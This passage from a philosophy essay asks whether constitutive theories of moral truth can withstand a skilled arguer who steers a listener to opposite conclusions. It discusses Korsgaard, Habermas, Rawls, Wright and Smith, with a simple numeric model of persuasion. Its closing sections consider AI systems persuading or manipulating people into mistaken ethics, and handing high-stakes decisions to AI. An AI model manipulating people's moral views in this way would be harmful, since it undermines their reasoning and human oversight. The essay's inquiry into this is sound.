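The adviser could argue from Ruth's authority over her own life. Ruth has reflected on her wish to die and endorses it, so it gives her a reason, and if reasons are public, her doctor should take it into account. Refusing her would put his judgment about what is worth enduring above hers. Or the adviser could argue that Ruth's capacity to reflect and choose is what deserves respect. Helping her die would then mean destroying something of unconditional value to relieve pain, and Kant objected to suicide on similar grounds. Both arguments appeal to the duty that Tomas can't lose, and he could end up on either side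 of the question.

Korsgaard's test for principles doesn't decide between the two. She holds that a principle is good or bad because of how the action and its purpose fit together. In an example from Plato, a man who refuses to return a borrowed weapon acts wrongly if he wants to keep it for himself, but rightly if the owner has gone mad and might hurt someone. The adviser can describe Ruth's doctor as ending a life to carry out the patient's considered decision or to stop pain, and the doctor may really have both purposes. Tomas might think that everyone could accept the first as a law but that the second treats a person's life as something to trade for comfort. So the adviser can still steer Tomas by choosing among true descriptions.

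The duty does rule out some acts. The doctor may not kill Ruth against her wishes to free her bed, and he may not lie about her illness so that she asks to die. No arguer could make these acts right, however many people she persuaded. But Tomas's committee probably didn't need advice about those acts.

The surgeon case looks easier for a Kantian because the surgeon would use the sixth patient without asking him. The adviser might answer that rational people could agree to a lottery in which a few healthy people die so that others can have their organs, since everyone's chance of a long life would improve. Most Kantians would reject the lottery, but they would have to explain why valuing humanity forbids it rather than requires it. If they succeeded, Tomas would have an answer about the surgeon that didn't depend on which case the adviser raised first.

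The adviser might also be able to leave the duty in place and find something to outweigh it. Korsgaard leaves open whether the laws of morality always override the obligations that come from a person's other identities, and she gives no account of how to settle such conflicts. If the adviser brought Tomas to see himself above all as a protector of the dying, Tomas would still have a duty to the sixth patient, but he might have a stronger obligation to the five.

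A duty of respect could help the Kantian explain why the adviser's method was wrong. Other constitutive theorists struggled to do this without assuming a moral truth they had yet to explain. A Kantian can say that manipulating Tomas fails to respect his capacity to reflect, even if the adviser persuades him that it is a compliment. But she told him nothing false, and he reasoned for himself throughout, so whether she manipulated him is itself a hard question about what respect requires.

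### Reasoning that differs between people

Walden thinks that Humeans and Kantians both overlook something between people's particular values and the features of reasoning that all agents share. He imagines Igor, who grew up in a culture of honour and has just been insulted. Igor seems to have a reason to challenge the man who insulted him to a duel. But Street's rule gives him a reason only to take the necessary means to his ends, and a duel isn't strictly necessary. He might keep his honour by giving a brilliant speech against duelling, or by humiliating the man in some ingenious way.

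Walden answers that Igor's upbringing has shaped which options he can seriously consider, so that for him a challenge really is the only way to keep his honour. He compares this background to a scientific paradigm, which helps determine what counts as a problem or a solution for scientists working within it. He argues that we should take this background as given when we work out someone's reasons. It is part of that person's practical reason but not of practical reason "as such", because other people reason against different backgrounds.

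These habits are harder to change than opinions. According to Walden, someone who discovers that her reasons depend on a value can re-evaluate it, but someone who has absorbed a whole way of seeing things, such as a racist one, may have to retrain herself. If Tomas grew up seeing patients as people whom doctors don't kill, a month of arguments might not change that. On Walden's view, he would have no reason to take an option that his background excludes from consideration.

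This gives Tomas more protection than Street's account does, but not the kind that Korsgaard wanted. Walden accepts that the background varies between communities and that people can train themselves out of it, as professional burglars do. The adviser retrained Tomas when she placed him on the transplant ward for a year. She may not need a year, because asking whether the surgeon may kill makes Tomas consider an option that his background would otherwise have kept out of his mind. The stability that protects Tomas would also protect the duel from its critics.

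### Changing the agent

If a duty comes from being an agent, the adviser might try to end it by making Tomas something other than an agent. Getting him to live by whim wouldn't work. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses "wanton" for a creature that doesn't care which of its desires moves it, and Korsgaard argues that a person can't be one. Someone who acts on every passing desire is following a principle, which is to treat passing desires as reasons. Complete obedience wouldn't work either. The widower who does whatever his preacher says has made obedience his law, and by Korsgaard's argument he still has to value the humanity that lets him adopt a law.

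The adviser could rid Tomas of his duties by destroying his ability to reflect, perhaps with drugs. He would then have no duties, just as a man in a coma has none, but she wouldn't have made killing right for him. She would also lose control over his moral conclusions, because he could no longer reach any. On Korsgaard's view, other people could still have duties to him, because we have obligations to living things that can't reflect.

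Gradual change is harder to assess. If the adviser answered every question before Tomas had thought about it, then after some years Tomas might reflect on little except trivial matters. On Korsgaard's account he would still be bound, because his mind would still have the structure that makes reflection possible. But a Kantian who builds more into agency, such as mutual recognition, may derive more duties from it while also making it easier to stop being an agent. If agency required recognising others, an arguer who turned Tomas into a thorough egoist might release him from the duties meant to restrain egoists.

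### Comparing the costs

*Constitutivism about Practical Reasons* (2018) explains that basing norms on the nature of agency is attractive because it lets a theorist justify universal norms without appealing to either irreducible normative truths or the variable parts of human psychology. The table compares what a Kantian would gain from this, if Korsgaard's whole argument worked, with what a Humean like Street can say.

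| Question | Humean | Kantian |
|---|---|---|
| Does a coherent Caligula have conclusive reason to torture people? | Yes | No |
| Did the young Alex, if he was a racist at heart, have a reason not to join the Klan? | Perhaps none | Yes, whatever he valued |
| May the doctor help Ruth die? | It depends on the doctor's values, and the answer can change with them | Respect for persons may not settle it |
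| What can an arguer change? | Any truth about reasons that depends on values she can replace | Duties that come from particular identities, and perhaps how respect applies in hard cases and how much it weighs |

The Humean can answer many detailed questions, because people have many detailed values, but has to accept the conclusion about Caligula and accept that an arguer can change the answers. The Kantian can call Alex's regret correct and can say that Tomas was wrong in May, if respect for persons forbids the killing. But she has to defend several disputed steps to reach these verdicts, and her view answers fewer questions.

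Most of the identities Korsgaard describes are as changeable as the values in Street's account, so the two views disagree mainly about whether an arguer could change one identity, that of a human being among others. The disagreement matters most when an arguer wants to make people cruel. In that case the Kantian must show that valuing one's own humanity commits one to valuing other people's. Caligula already thinks he is important, so an argument that stops at the value of his own humanity gives him no reason to spare anyone.

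## Deliberation among many people

Korsgaard starts with a single agent and struggles to show that an agent who values her own humanity is committed to valuing anyone else's. Other theorists start with a group and hold that a norm is valid, or a principle is just, because everyone it affects could accept it. This seems to make the adviser's task much harder, because she would have to win over everyone affected, and any of them could object to what she told the others.

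### Habermas's conditions

Habermas called his theory discourse ethics. In *Communicative Ethics* (1998), he considers a society whose members no longer share a religion or a way of life but still want to settle moral conflicts by argument. He thinks the practice of arguing is all they still have in common. His discourse principle is that a norm can claim validity only if everyone concerned could accept it in a practical discourse, a discussion in which people try to convince one another with reasons. For moral norms he adds a principle of universalization, which holds that a norm is valid when all concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the foreseeable effects of its general observance on each person's interests and values.

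He lists four conditions that people take for granted whenever they seriously argue:

- Anyone who could make a relevant contribution may take part.
- Everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute.
- Participants mean what they say.
- Nothing coerces them, from outside or within, so only the better reasons move them to say yes or no.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, an earlier list that Habermas borrowed from Robert Alexy is more detailed about contributing. It allows everyone to question or introduce any assertion and to express attitudes, desires and needs.

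Habermas thinks that agreement after a proper discussion indicates that a factual claim is true, but helps to make a norm valid. His view is therefore at least partly constitutive, although he says that moral insight involves discovery as well as construction. Participants cannot choose the rules of argument, because nobody could argue against those rules without relying on them. He denies that they are moral rules, which gives him a reason to exclude liars without first assuming that lying is wrong.

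Suppose the adviser joins Tomas's committee as an ordinary member. She speaks no longer than anyone else, believes everything she says and threatens nobody. But she has an answer to every objection, and she knows which case to raise just before lunch. A nurse on the committee feels that something is wrong with comparing the surgeon case to the lifeboat case. The nurse is free to say so, though she can't work out what is wrong, and when she tries to explain, the adviser replies politely and convincingly.

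The adviser meets all four conditions, which give everyone an equal right to speak but do nothing about unequal skill. Habermas infers from the conditions that "nothing but reasons can tip the balance", and that may well be true of this committee. But the adviser strongly influences which reasons her colleagues hear first and how they understand them. Habermas could reply that being influenced by the order of the cases is a form of internal coercion, but he would then have to say how much influence is too much, as theorists must when they write exclusion clauses for individual reflection.

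The sincerity condition restricts her more than it may seem. If she is a utilitarian, she can't spend the other month defending individual rights as though she believed in them. But an equally skilled colleague who does believe in them could defend them sincerely, and the committee's conclusion would then depend on which of the two joined.

The requirement that everyone concerned could accept the norm also restricts her. A norm that lets surgeons kill healthy patients has to be acceptable to the people they might kill. How much this restricts her depends on what "could" means, which raises the earlier question of which paths count. If one proper discussion ending in agreement is enough, an adviser who can persuade everyone of either side makes contradictory norms valid. If every proper discussion has to end in agreement, she has to convince everyone to establish a norm, but she can prevent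 any norm from being valid by persuading one person to hold out against it.

Not everyone concerned can attend, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas has to let participants speak for absent people, including those not yet born, so an actual discussion could involve only two people. Tomas and his adviser's evening conversations over a single month, in which they try to imagine everyone else's point of view, might count as a practical discourse.

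### Whether "better" means more than "more persuasive"

Habermas's conditions are meant to leave "the unforced force of the better argument" as the only influence on participants. If the better argument is whichever one convinces people under those conditions, the adviser's arguments are better by definition. Otherwise, the theorist has to say what else makes an argument better.

Habermas grants that participants can also debate what counts as a good argument, so he relies mainly on the procedure. But in that debate, the adviser might persuade the committee that a good moral argument always brings cases under a general principle. The nurse's unease would then not count as an argument.

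Some standards for arguments don't depend on who is convinced. An argument can contain a false premise or an invalid step, and David Botting holds that theories of argumentation share the task of explaining what is wrong with fallacies. An adviser who avoids falsehoods and fallacies meets these standards, but moral disputes often depend on comparisons that the standards don't cover. *Habermas and the force of dialectical argument* (1995) argues that Habermas relies on the force of the better argument without setting out the theory of meaning and inference that he needs. He usually assumes fixed meanings and step-by-step inference, but scientists also argue by metaphor and analogy. Moral philosophers argue this way too. Logic doesn't settle whether killing one patient for his organs is more like steering a lifeboat towards five swimmers or more like framing an innocent man to stop a riot.

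A theorist could instead judge an argument by how it works on people. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) define rational persuasion by AI systems as persuasion through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage people's decision-making. They note that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence that exercise is healthy and also shame a client about his body. The adviser's method is even harder to classify, because only the order of her arguments exploits a bias.

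An observer also can't easily tell which kind of persuasion has taken place. Hanrieder (2011), in *The false promise of the better argument*, criticises scholars of international politics who explain changes in norms by saying that the better argument won. Nobody can observe genuine persuasion, she argues, so these scholars end up relying on their own view of which argument was better. Similarly, the minutes of Tomas's committee would show that the members had changed their minds after hearing reasons, but a reader with no opinion about the surgeon couldn't tell whether the best argument or the best arguer had persuaded them.

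So "better" can mean more than "more persuasive", but the difference is probably too small to protect the committee. Standards of logic and accuracy rule out many bad arguments without assuming any moral truth. But they don't rank two valid arguments whose premises the listener finds equally plausible, and an adviser who obeys the rules would mostly use such arguments.

### Rawls's choosers and the people who design the choice

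Rawls avoids the problem of unequal skill by replacing the conversation with a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes parties who represent free and equal citizens and choose behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from them their personal characteristics, their values and their social and historical circumstances. They know general facts about psychology, economics and other sciences. They choose from a list of conceptions of justice, picking the one that would best serve their fundamental interests. Rawls argues that they would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and economic inequalities only where these most benefit the worst off.

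Since nothing relevant distinguishes one party from another, they all reason alike, so one imaginary chooser can stand for everybody and the adviser has nobody to talk to. Their choice is meant to follow from the description of their situation, much as a person's reasons follow from her standpoint on Street's account. If the original position correctly represents actual citizens' deepest convictions about justice, they are committed to the resulting principles even if somebody has talked them out of accepting them.

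But the description of the situation then determines the result. John Locke also imagined free and equal people agreeing on a political order, but his parties know their sex, race and wealth. On Rawls's reading, most of them could rationally give up their equal political rights for the benefits of political society, and Locke accepts as legitimate a constitution under which only men with enough property can vote. Even a much smaller change in the description can alter the result. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a chooser who assumes an equal chance of being anyone in society, and argued that this person would pick the arrangement with the highest average well-being. Rawls's parties have no basis for estimating their chances, so they guard against the worst outcome.

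Rawls acknowledged the importance of the design in *A Theory of Justice*, where he calls the original position a hypothetical situation "characterized so as to lead to a certain conception of justice". He justified the design by arguing that people would find its conditions reasonable on reflection, and that the resulting principles fit their considered judgments. This is reflective equilibrium again, and the adviser can influence it. She can ignore the imaginary parties and talk to the people who decide how to describe them. In one month, she might convince Tomas that an impartial chooser should assume an equal chance of being anybody, and in the other that nobody should gamble with a whole life on odds they don't know. She could also argue about which conceptions of justice belong on the list, since the parties can choose only from that list.

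How much this matters depends again on whether a design is correct because its designers endorse it. On Southwood's reading of Rawls it isn't, so the adviser can only lead the designers into a mistake. If the right design is whichever one they would accept after reflection, she can change what justice requires.

T. M. Scanlon's test raises the same question about the word "reasonably". In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement. People look for such principles by comparing different individuals' objections. The adviser may persuade the sixth patient that it is fair for surgeons to kill people like him, but the patient's opinion doesn't settle the matter, because it could still be reasonable for him to reject the principle.

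Scanlon can say this because he doesn't think that truths about reasons depend on anyone's endorsement. His test therefore relies on those truths to protect moral truth from the adviser. A theorist who said that an objection is reasonable if we would think so after reflection would let the adviser influence moral truth again, because she could influence our reflection. She might describe what would happen to the sixth patient under the principle as death, which each of the other five also faces, or as death at the hands of his own doctor, which none of them faces.

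### Protecting people or giving them a say

Theorists could also protect the group by counting only what its members would accept if they were much better reasoners. Besch (2018), in *On Justification, Idealization, and Discursive Purchase*, examines how this affects the actual members. He considers accounts on which a view is valid or justified because people could accept it in a way that counts as authoritative. By "discursive purchase" he means the influence a person's say has on the outcome, given her actual abilities and opinions.

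Besch compares two practices of justification. In one, Betty's refusal counts against a proposal if she has thought it over and can't coherently accept it. In the other, her refusal counts only if an ideally informed and reasonable "Better Betty" would also refuse. The second practice still officially treats Betty as someone to whom others owe a justification, but she has hardly any influence unless she happens to agree with Better Betty. Besch concludes that the more a standard idealizes people, relative to their actual abilities, the less say it can give them. Formally equal standing can also hide unequal influence. If a standard suits the way a dominant group already reasons, members of a marginal group may have to filter and second-guess their own views before those views count.

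An arguer makes this trade-off harder. Better Betty may be able to resist the adviser, but a committee that consults only her ignores the actual Betty. If it counts whatever the actual Betty thinks, it also counts whatever the adviser has led her to think.

Besch proposes that, at a minimum, someone who can't coherently accept a view after considering it should have a real opportunity to reject it in a way that counts. This would help the nurse, as long as the committee doesn't require her to out-argue the adviser first. She can reject the comparison between the surgeon and the lifeboat because it conflicts with her other convictions, even though she can't explain what is wrong with it. A low bar for refusing therefore gives some protection against a much better arguer.

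The power to reject a norm doesn't protect Tomas, who no longer wants to refuse, and the adviser could use it by persuading someone to reject a good norm. The damage would depend on how much a rejection counts. Besch assumes only that a rejection gives some reason to doubt a view or means the view needs further justification. On Rainer Forst's more demanding theory, people have something closer to a veto, so the one person the adviser persuaded could block the norm.

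Besch also considers improving people's abilities, for instance through civic education or training in deliberation, so that more of them meet a demanding standard. He worries that this might be impermissibly paternalistic. An arguer would also have a reason to run the training.

### Rival arguers

So far, no one on the committee has been able to argue as well as the adviser. Habermas describes argument as a "cooperative competition", and a defender might hope that several skilled arguers with different aims would offset one another's influence. The nurse would then need only a colleague who could put her worry into words.

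Rivals would probably help most against an arguer who leaves things out. If the adviser mentions only the five patients whom the organs would save, a rival has good reason to describe the sixth. Competition could also expose false claims, which listeners seem bad at noticing themselves. It is less clear that competition would remove the effects of order. In the small model, suppose one adviser gives the lifeboat argument and another the surgeon argument. If Tomas starts level and restores coherence after each speech, the first speaker wins even if the second is somewhat better and adds 3 to her principle instead of 2. If he hears both before restoring coherence, the order doesn't matter, but the better adviser then needs an advantage of only one point to win him over.

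So for rivals to offset one another, they would have to be about equally skilled at persuading the particular listener, and neither could gain from the order in which they speak. They would also have to have no shared interest in leaving something out. Two advisers who disagree about the surgeon may both want the committee to ignore the burden transplants place on patients in other wards, and both may keep quiet about it without conspiring. Every serious position would need an advocate, but animals and future people can't choose one. Finally, the listeners would have to be able to judge the arguments. A committee that can't follow either expert may side with the more fluent one, or disregard the arguments and vote as it would have anyway.

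We can only conjecture whether these conditions would be enough in practice. None of the experiments described earlier had two opposed persuaders address the same listener. The closest evidence comes from the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the AI lost its advantage over coached human debaters when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and speed. This suggests that limiting how much each side says might equalize persuaders better than giving them an equal right to speak. But those persuaders never faced each other, so the result doesn't show that their effects would cancel.

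Habermas's own history of public debate gives some reason to doubt that rivalry among arguers prevents control. In a 1962 book, he described how critical discussion among private citizens gave way to bargaining between interest groups, in a public sphere that states and corporations could easily manage through public relations. Many groups competed, but the public mostly applauded decisions that others had already made.

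Even if rivals did cancel each other out perfectly, Tomas would still be evenly divided if he began that way. Someone must also decide which rivals to invite, who speaks first and when to take the vote. If the adviser chairs the committee, she decides these things. She can then let two honest opponents make all the arguments and still have a good idea of how Tomas will vote.

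## Which conclusions count as endorsed: tests of robustness to argument

Whoever chairs Tomas's committee has some control over the path of its discussion. That control would matter less if the truth for Tomas didn't depend on where any single path ends. A theorist could count as true for S only the conclusions that S would endorse on many different paths, including those an opponent would choose to overturn them. If Tomas would condemn torture for fun after any month of conversation the adviser could plan, she can't affect whether torture for fun is wrong for him.

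Testing for robustness resembles the demand that S endorse a claim on every path of deliberation, which leaves few contested claims true. But the theorist can say in advance how much the paths may vary, so one unusual sequence of books needn't defeat a claim.

### Four tests

- A claim passes the *order test* if, given a fixed list of facts and arguments, S would endorse it after hearing the whole list in any order.
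- It passes the *opposition test* if S, having come to rest endorsing it, would still endorse it after the strongest case an opponent could make with a stated number of arguments.
- It passes the *stability test* if S could reach a body of information that justifies it and would go on justifying it however much S then learned.
- It passes the *agreement test* if more than a stated share of S's paths, or of people, would end in endorsement.

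The order test is the easiest to apply and to evade. If Tomas waited until he had heard everything on the list before restoring coherence, the order couldn't matter, and whatever he concluded would pass. But an adviser who wrote the list could still favour the utilitarian principle by including three arguments for it and only one for individual claims. A conclusion that passes can also be overturned by an argument that wasn't on the list, so a theorist might add the opposition test.

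### How much argument a conclusion can withstand

In the small model, each argument adds 2 to the principle it favours. Suppose Tomas is at rest with the utilitarian principle P ahead of the principle Q by a lead of *d*. An opponent gives him *k* arguments for Q, which nobody answers, before he pauses to restore coherence. Q overtakes P if 2*k* is greater than *d*, so the margin of his conclusion is

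> the smallest whole number *k* for which 2*k* > *d*.

One argument reverses a lead of 1, two reverse a lead of 3, and four reverse a lead of 7. If 2*k* equals *d*, the principles are tied and Tomas has no view until he hears more.

These figures assume that he hears all the opponent's arguments without pausing. Whenever he pauses while P is still ahead, P gains 1 and Q loses 1, which cancels the effect of one of her arguments. The table shows how long she needs if he restores coherence at the end of every evening.

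| Lead of P | Arguments needed without a pause | Evenings needed at two arguments each | Evenings needed at one argument each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | She never succeeds |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | She never succeeds |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | She never succeeds |

If the opponent makes one argument an evening, any lead above 2 is safe forever, but if she makes two, every lead shrinks by 2 a night until Q overtakes. A theorist who uses the opposition test therefore has to specify how fast the opponent may argue as well as how much she may say.

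The margin also depends on when the theorist measures it. After one round of the lifeboat and surgeon arguments, the Tomas who started level has a lead of 4, which would take three arguments to overturn. After ten rounds his lead is 40, which would take 21 arguments to overturn. So an adviser can give a conclusion a large margin by repeating herself. If the theorist measures the margin before the month begins, the level Tomas has no lead, and one argument is enough to settle his view.

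### Justification that further learning can't undo

A theorist can drop the limit on the opponent by requiring a claim to withstand everything S could learn. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, defends a notion of this kind, superassertibility. A statement is assertible when the standards of a practice justify someone in asserting it on the information they have. It is superassertible if it is assertible in some state of information and remains so however much anyone enlarges or improves that state.

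Wright wants to show that moral claims can be true even if there are no moral facts independent of moral thinking. He proposes that a moral truth could be a superassertible moral claim. This proposal suits subjects in which it makes little sense to imagine truths that people could never recognise. He compares morality to comedy, where we can't easily make sense of a joke being funny if no human could ever see that it was.

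C. S. Peirce, the American pragmatist, took truth to be what people would be justified in asserting at the ideal limit of inquiry, when all the relevant information is in. A claim is superassertible if it keeps its justification as inquiry goes on, so this account doesn't require an ideal limit or a mind that has taken in every fact.

Superassertibility also gives Tomas some protection, because it depends on what his information justifies, not on what he ends up thinking. He has considered the same cases and facts by the end of either month. If these justify letting the surgeon kill, they do so in both cases, and the Tomas who condemns the killing is mistaken. If they justify neither verdict, neither is superassertible unless further information could settle the matter. And if people can always combine two bodies of information into one, a claim and its negation can't both be superassertible,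 since the combined body would have to justify both.

But somebody has to judge what the information justifies, and for that Wright relies on the standards that already govern moral argument. He leaves open whose standards these are. An optimist may expect people to refine their standards through moral thinking and gradually come to agree. An arguer could then join in the refining, because people's standards for comparing cases come partly from earlier arguments. Others may think that the standards belong to a particular culture or period and have no tendency to spread. In that case, an arguer could change moral truth by changing the local standards over a generation or two. Wright accepts that we can recognise moral progress only by using the moral sensibilities we already have.

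Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, objects that Wright overlooks how many of our tests can go wrong even in ideal conditions. If a medical test is usually right but a run of misleading results is always possible, a correct diagnosis could lose its justification for a while even if every doctor behaved perfectly. Wright's definition allows for one such run, because the diagnosis can count as superassertible from a later stage, after the doctors have seen the misleading results and corrected for them. But if another bad run is always possible, no stage is late enough. Thought experiments are probably less reliable than medical tests, so a moral theorist has more reason to worry about this. An arguer could stop a claim from being superassertible without refuting it for good, as long as at every stage there was some further true material that would make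 it look unjustified for a time.

### Agreement among fully rational people

Michael Smith required more than majority agreement. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, attributes two claims to Smith's 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, that truths about reasons require "convergence in the hypothetical desires of fully rational creatures" and that we have grounds for some confidence that such creatures would converge. Sobel argues that Smith doesn't adequately justify either claim.

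Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, explains why he wanted convergence. A person's desires can be general, coherent and unified and still be peculiar to that person, in which case what is desirable would vary from one person to another. Agreement among everyone alive wouldn't solve this problem. Even if they all wanted only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible, that would be an accident, since people with other desires might have existed instead. So he required agreement among all *possible* fully rational beings. An arguer who merely converted everyone alive would not meet this requirement, because possible people she could never have met count too.

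Because Smith requires unanimity among fully rational people, a single holdout can prevent a moral claim from being true. *The Moral Problem* discusses Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who sees no reason to spare people outside his own circle. If he could be fully rational and still not want to spare them, it wouldn't be right in Smith's sense for anyone to spare them. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith's answer to this example is inadequate. An arguer could exploit the unanimity requirement, since one fully rational person who favored theft would be enough to make it no longer true that theft is wrong.

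Smith was optimistic partly because moral argument has tended to bring people to agree. He inferred that fully rational people should be able to resolve the disagreements that now look hopeless. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* examines this inference. Its strength depends on why people came to agree, since conquest and imitation can also spread a moral view. Even when argument produced the agreement, we can't tell from the historical record whether the arguments were sound or merely persuasive, because in both cases people argued and then agreed.

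Smith now thinks his 1994 approach fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises carefully and find grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon ends up thinking that morality consists of principles people could agree on. To say which of them reasoned ideally, Smith would have to know whose premises were credible. He can't define credible premises as those that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because agreement among ideal reasoners was supposed to establish what is desirable. In 1994 he tried to disqualify reasoners guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he couldn't say what these were without presupposing where ideal reasoners would end up. The adviser's two months raise the same problem by leading one man to opposing conclusions. Smith has since turned to an argument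 from the nature of agency, which he thinks supports deontological requirements.

Derek Parfit made a similar prediction for a different purpose. In *On What Matters* (2011), he claimed that people would have similar normative beliefs if they knew the relevant facts, used the same normative concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. Parfit was a realist, so he didn't think agreement would make the beliefs true. But he thought that if people would still disagree deeply in ideal conditions, it would be hard to maintain that they can recognise moral truths by intuition.

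If the adviser could keep fully informed and rational people divided about the surgeon forever, then on Smith's 1994 view there would be no fact about whether the surgeon may operate. Parfit could say that there is a fact and that the adviser is a distorting influence, which he can define as one that leads people away from the truth.

### How strong the opponent is

If the adviser has total control over Tomas, she can bring him from any view to any other with some sequence of arguments. Every claim therefore fails an opposition test that doesn't limit her arguments. Every claim also fails the stability test if Tomas loses his justification whenever a permitted argument changes his mind. If she has the same control over everyone, no claim has unanimous agreement. A claim could still be endorsed on a majority of paths, but only if the theorist gave little weight to the paths the adviser would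 choose.

If no conclusion passes the test, the account implies that no moral claim is true, neither that torture for fun is wrong nor that the surgeon may kill. This is close to the view of the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who held that moral claims are meant to be true but never are. Wright complains that such a view reduces moral talk to bad faith, because it gives people who accept it no reason to keep debating what is right.

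Some conclusions survive an opponent with limited control. If she can make at most *K* arguments before a pause, every conclusion with a lead of more than 2*K* survives. Suppose Tomas has a lead of 3 for his view on paying kidney donors, 7 for his view of the surgeon and 30 for his condemnation of torture. All three survive one argument, the last two survive three, and only the condemnation of torture survives ten. Real people probably hold some conclusions that would survive in this way, although the experiments did not test this directly.

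The theorist still has to choose *K*. If *K* is whatever the best living arguer can manage, a claim could stop being true when a better arguer appears. If *K* is whatever the best possible arguer could manage, nobody knows how large *K* is or whether any claim would survive. The theorist could avoid choosing by reporting each claim's margin, so that claims are more or less robust. That would be useful to Tomas, but it wouldn't be truth as most people understand it. Wright's basic principles about truth include that a claim can't be more or less true.

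### The dogmatist

Viktor believes that his own people matter more than outsiders, and no argument has ever moved him. He would keep this view regardless of the order in which he heard the arguments, the strength of the opposing case, what he learned, or the path his deliberation took. The same is true of all his other moral opinions, even the minor ones. If passing these tests were enough for truth, Viktor would hold many more moral truths than Tomas, who listens to people.

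A large margin can come from a strong conviction or from a reluctance to be moved. If each opposing argument is worth *w* instead of 2, the margin is the smallest number of arguments *k* for which *wk* is greater than the lead *d*. Tomas, with a lead of 7 and arguments worth 2, gives way after four arguments. A man with a lead of only 1, for whom each argument is worth a quarter, gives way after five, so his faint preference is more robust than Tomas's strong one. For Viktor, *w* is zero, so no number of arguments is enough.

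Requiring S to be open to persuasion in general would also disqualify most people's conviction that torture for fun is wrong, since they are as immovable about it as Viktor is about outsiders. Theorists introduced tests of robustness to protect convictions like the one about torture, so they need some difference between it and Viktor's. A realist can say that torture for fun really is wrong, but on the constitutive reading the tests were supposed to deliver that conclusion, so they can't presuppose it.

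Superassertibility does better than the tests based on what S would go on endorsing, because the standards of moral argument may fail to justify Viktor's view even if he will never give it up. Wright adds that someone who denies independent moral facts can still call such a person's failing a moral one, though only people with moral commitments will recognise it. The test works if Viktor lives among people who argue more openly than he does. But if his whole community shares his habits and the standards are local, the community's view of outsiders may be superassertible there.

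A belief can also seem robust because the person who holds it ignores arguments against it. In an example from Ranalli's *An Ethics of Philosophical Belief*, Sarah reads a journal article arguing that love doesn't exist. She can't find a flaw in it, so she stops being sure that her partner Clara loves her, until a reply in another journal restores her confidence. Ranalli thinks that Clara could rightly feel wronged, and that Sarah shouldn't have let such articles affect her confidence either way. He argues that we may set aside theoretical arguments against beliefs about the people closest to us, even when doing so is irrational.

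Ranalli is asking what a person may believe, and the permission wouldn't make Sarah's belief more likely to be true. If she never reads the article, her belief survives only because she hasn't encountered what it says. He also denies the permission to racists and other "bad believers", because the badness of their beliefs outweighs what they would lose by giving them up. A constitutive theorist who copied this restriction would need to know which beliefs are bad before applying the test.

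The theorist can deal with refusal to listen by counting only the paths on which S hears the opposing arguments and understands them, perhaps well enough to restate them to an opponent's satisfaction. But Viktor might restate them perfectly and still not care. The requirement could also exclude the conclusions of people who have a good reason to stop listening, such as Tomas if he has learned that the adviser could have convinced him of either view.

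An arguer can exploit this by converting someone first and then teaching him to discount objections. After she has converted the level Tomas, his new view has a lead of 4 and a margin of three arguments. If she then persuades him to give other people's objections half their former weight, the margin rises to five. If she persuades him to give them no weight, her conclusion will pass any test that begins from his new state.

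### Whose paths and whose votes

The agreement test lets a theorist ignore occasional holdouts and rare paths, but it requires a way to weight the paths. Counting them equally doesn't work, because an arguer can multiply the paths that favour her by inventing variations on a case. If a theorist instead weights each path by how likely S is to follow it, the truth for Tomas would depend on which books the local shop stocks, and a government could change that truth by printing only one kind of textbook.

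Another option is to give more weight to paths on which S reasons well. Theorists agree on some of what this involves, such as avoiding contradictions, but they disagree about how much weight a judgment about a particular case should have against an attractive general principle. This is also much of the disagreement between Tomas's two selves. The utilitarian Tomas discounted his recoil from the surgeon because a simple principle explained his other judgments, while the defender of rights thinks the surgeon case refutes that principle. The more a weighting favours simplicity over fidelity to particular judgments, the more it will favour the utilitarian over the defender of rights.

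The theorist has to make similar choices about whether the dead and the unborn get a vote, and whether anyone's vote counts for more. Even giving each person one vote expresses a moral view about equality, which a believer in aristocracy rejects. If she hopes to explain every moral truth by agreement, she can't assume that view, because the agreement is supposed to settle whether people count equally.

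### Training AI systems to argue well

Two 2026 proposals about AI systems depend on what it means to argue well about morality. The first is to train a system to be much better at making correct arguments than at persuading people of incorrect ones. The worry is that even a friendly system might be persuasive enough to lead humanity permanently into a mistaken ethics. Having professional philosophers grade the system's arguments would train it to produce whatever philosophers find convincing, so the proposal is instead to penalise the system whenever a human judge approves a provably wrong argument. The person who sketched this method thinks it probably wouldn't work, but that some method should.

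Success here means being correct whether or not anyone is convinced. That standard makes sense for questions with provable answers, and a realist can hope that a system trained on those would also stop misleading people about morality. On the constitutive reading, a correct moral argument may just be one that would convince people in ideal conditions. The trainers could then aim only for a system that persuades people who are rested, informed and have heard the other side, and that fails to persuade people who are tired or hurried. Such a system would be worth having, but this aim wouldn't rule out a system that could convince well-rested people of anything.

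The trainers might instead test for robustness, rewarding the system only if a listener still held the conclusion after a rival system had argued against it. This would discourage tricks that a good opponent could expose, but it would also reward the system for making listeners stubborn, since a listener who no longer cares about objections will keep any conclusion.

In the other proposal, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. The systems would first have to prove trustworthy, skilled at philosophy and successful with smaller decisions. The writer fears that people will otherwise fix today's values in place, which would be like letting the ancient Egyptians fix theirs for everyone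 after them.

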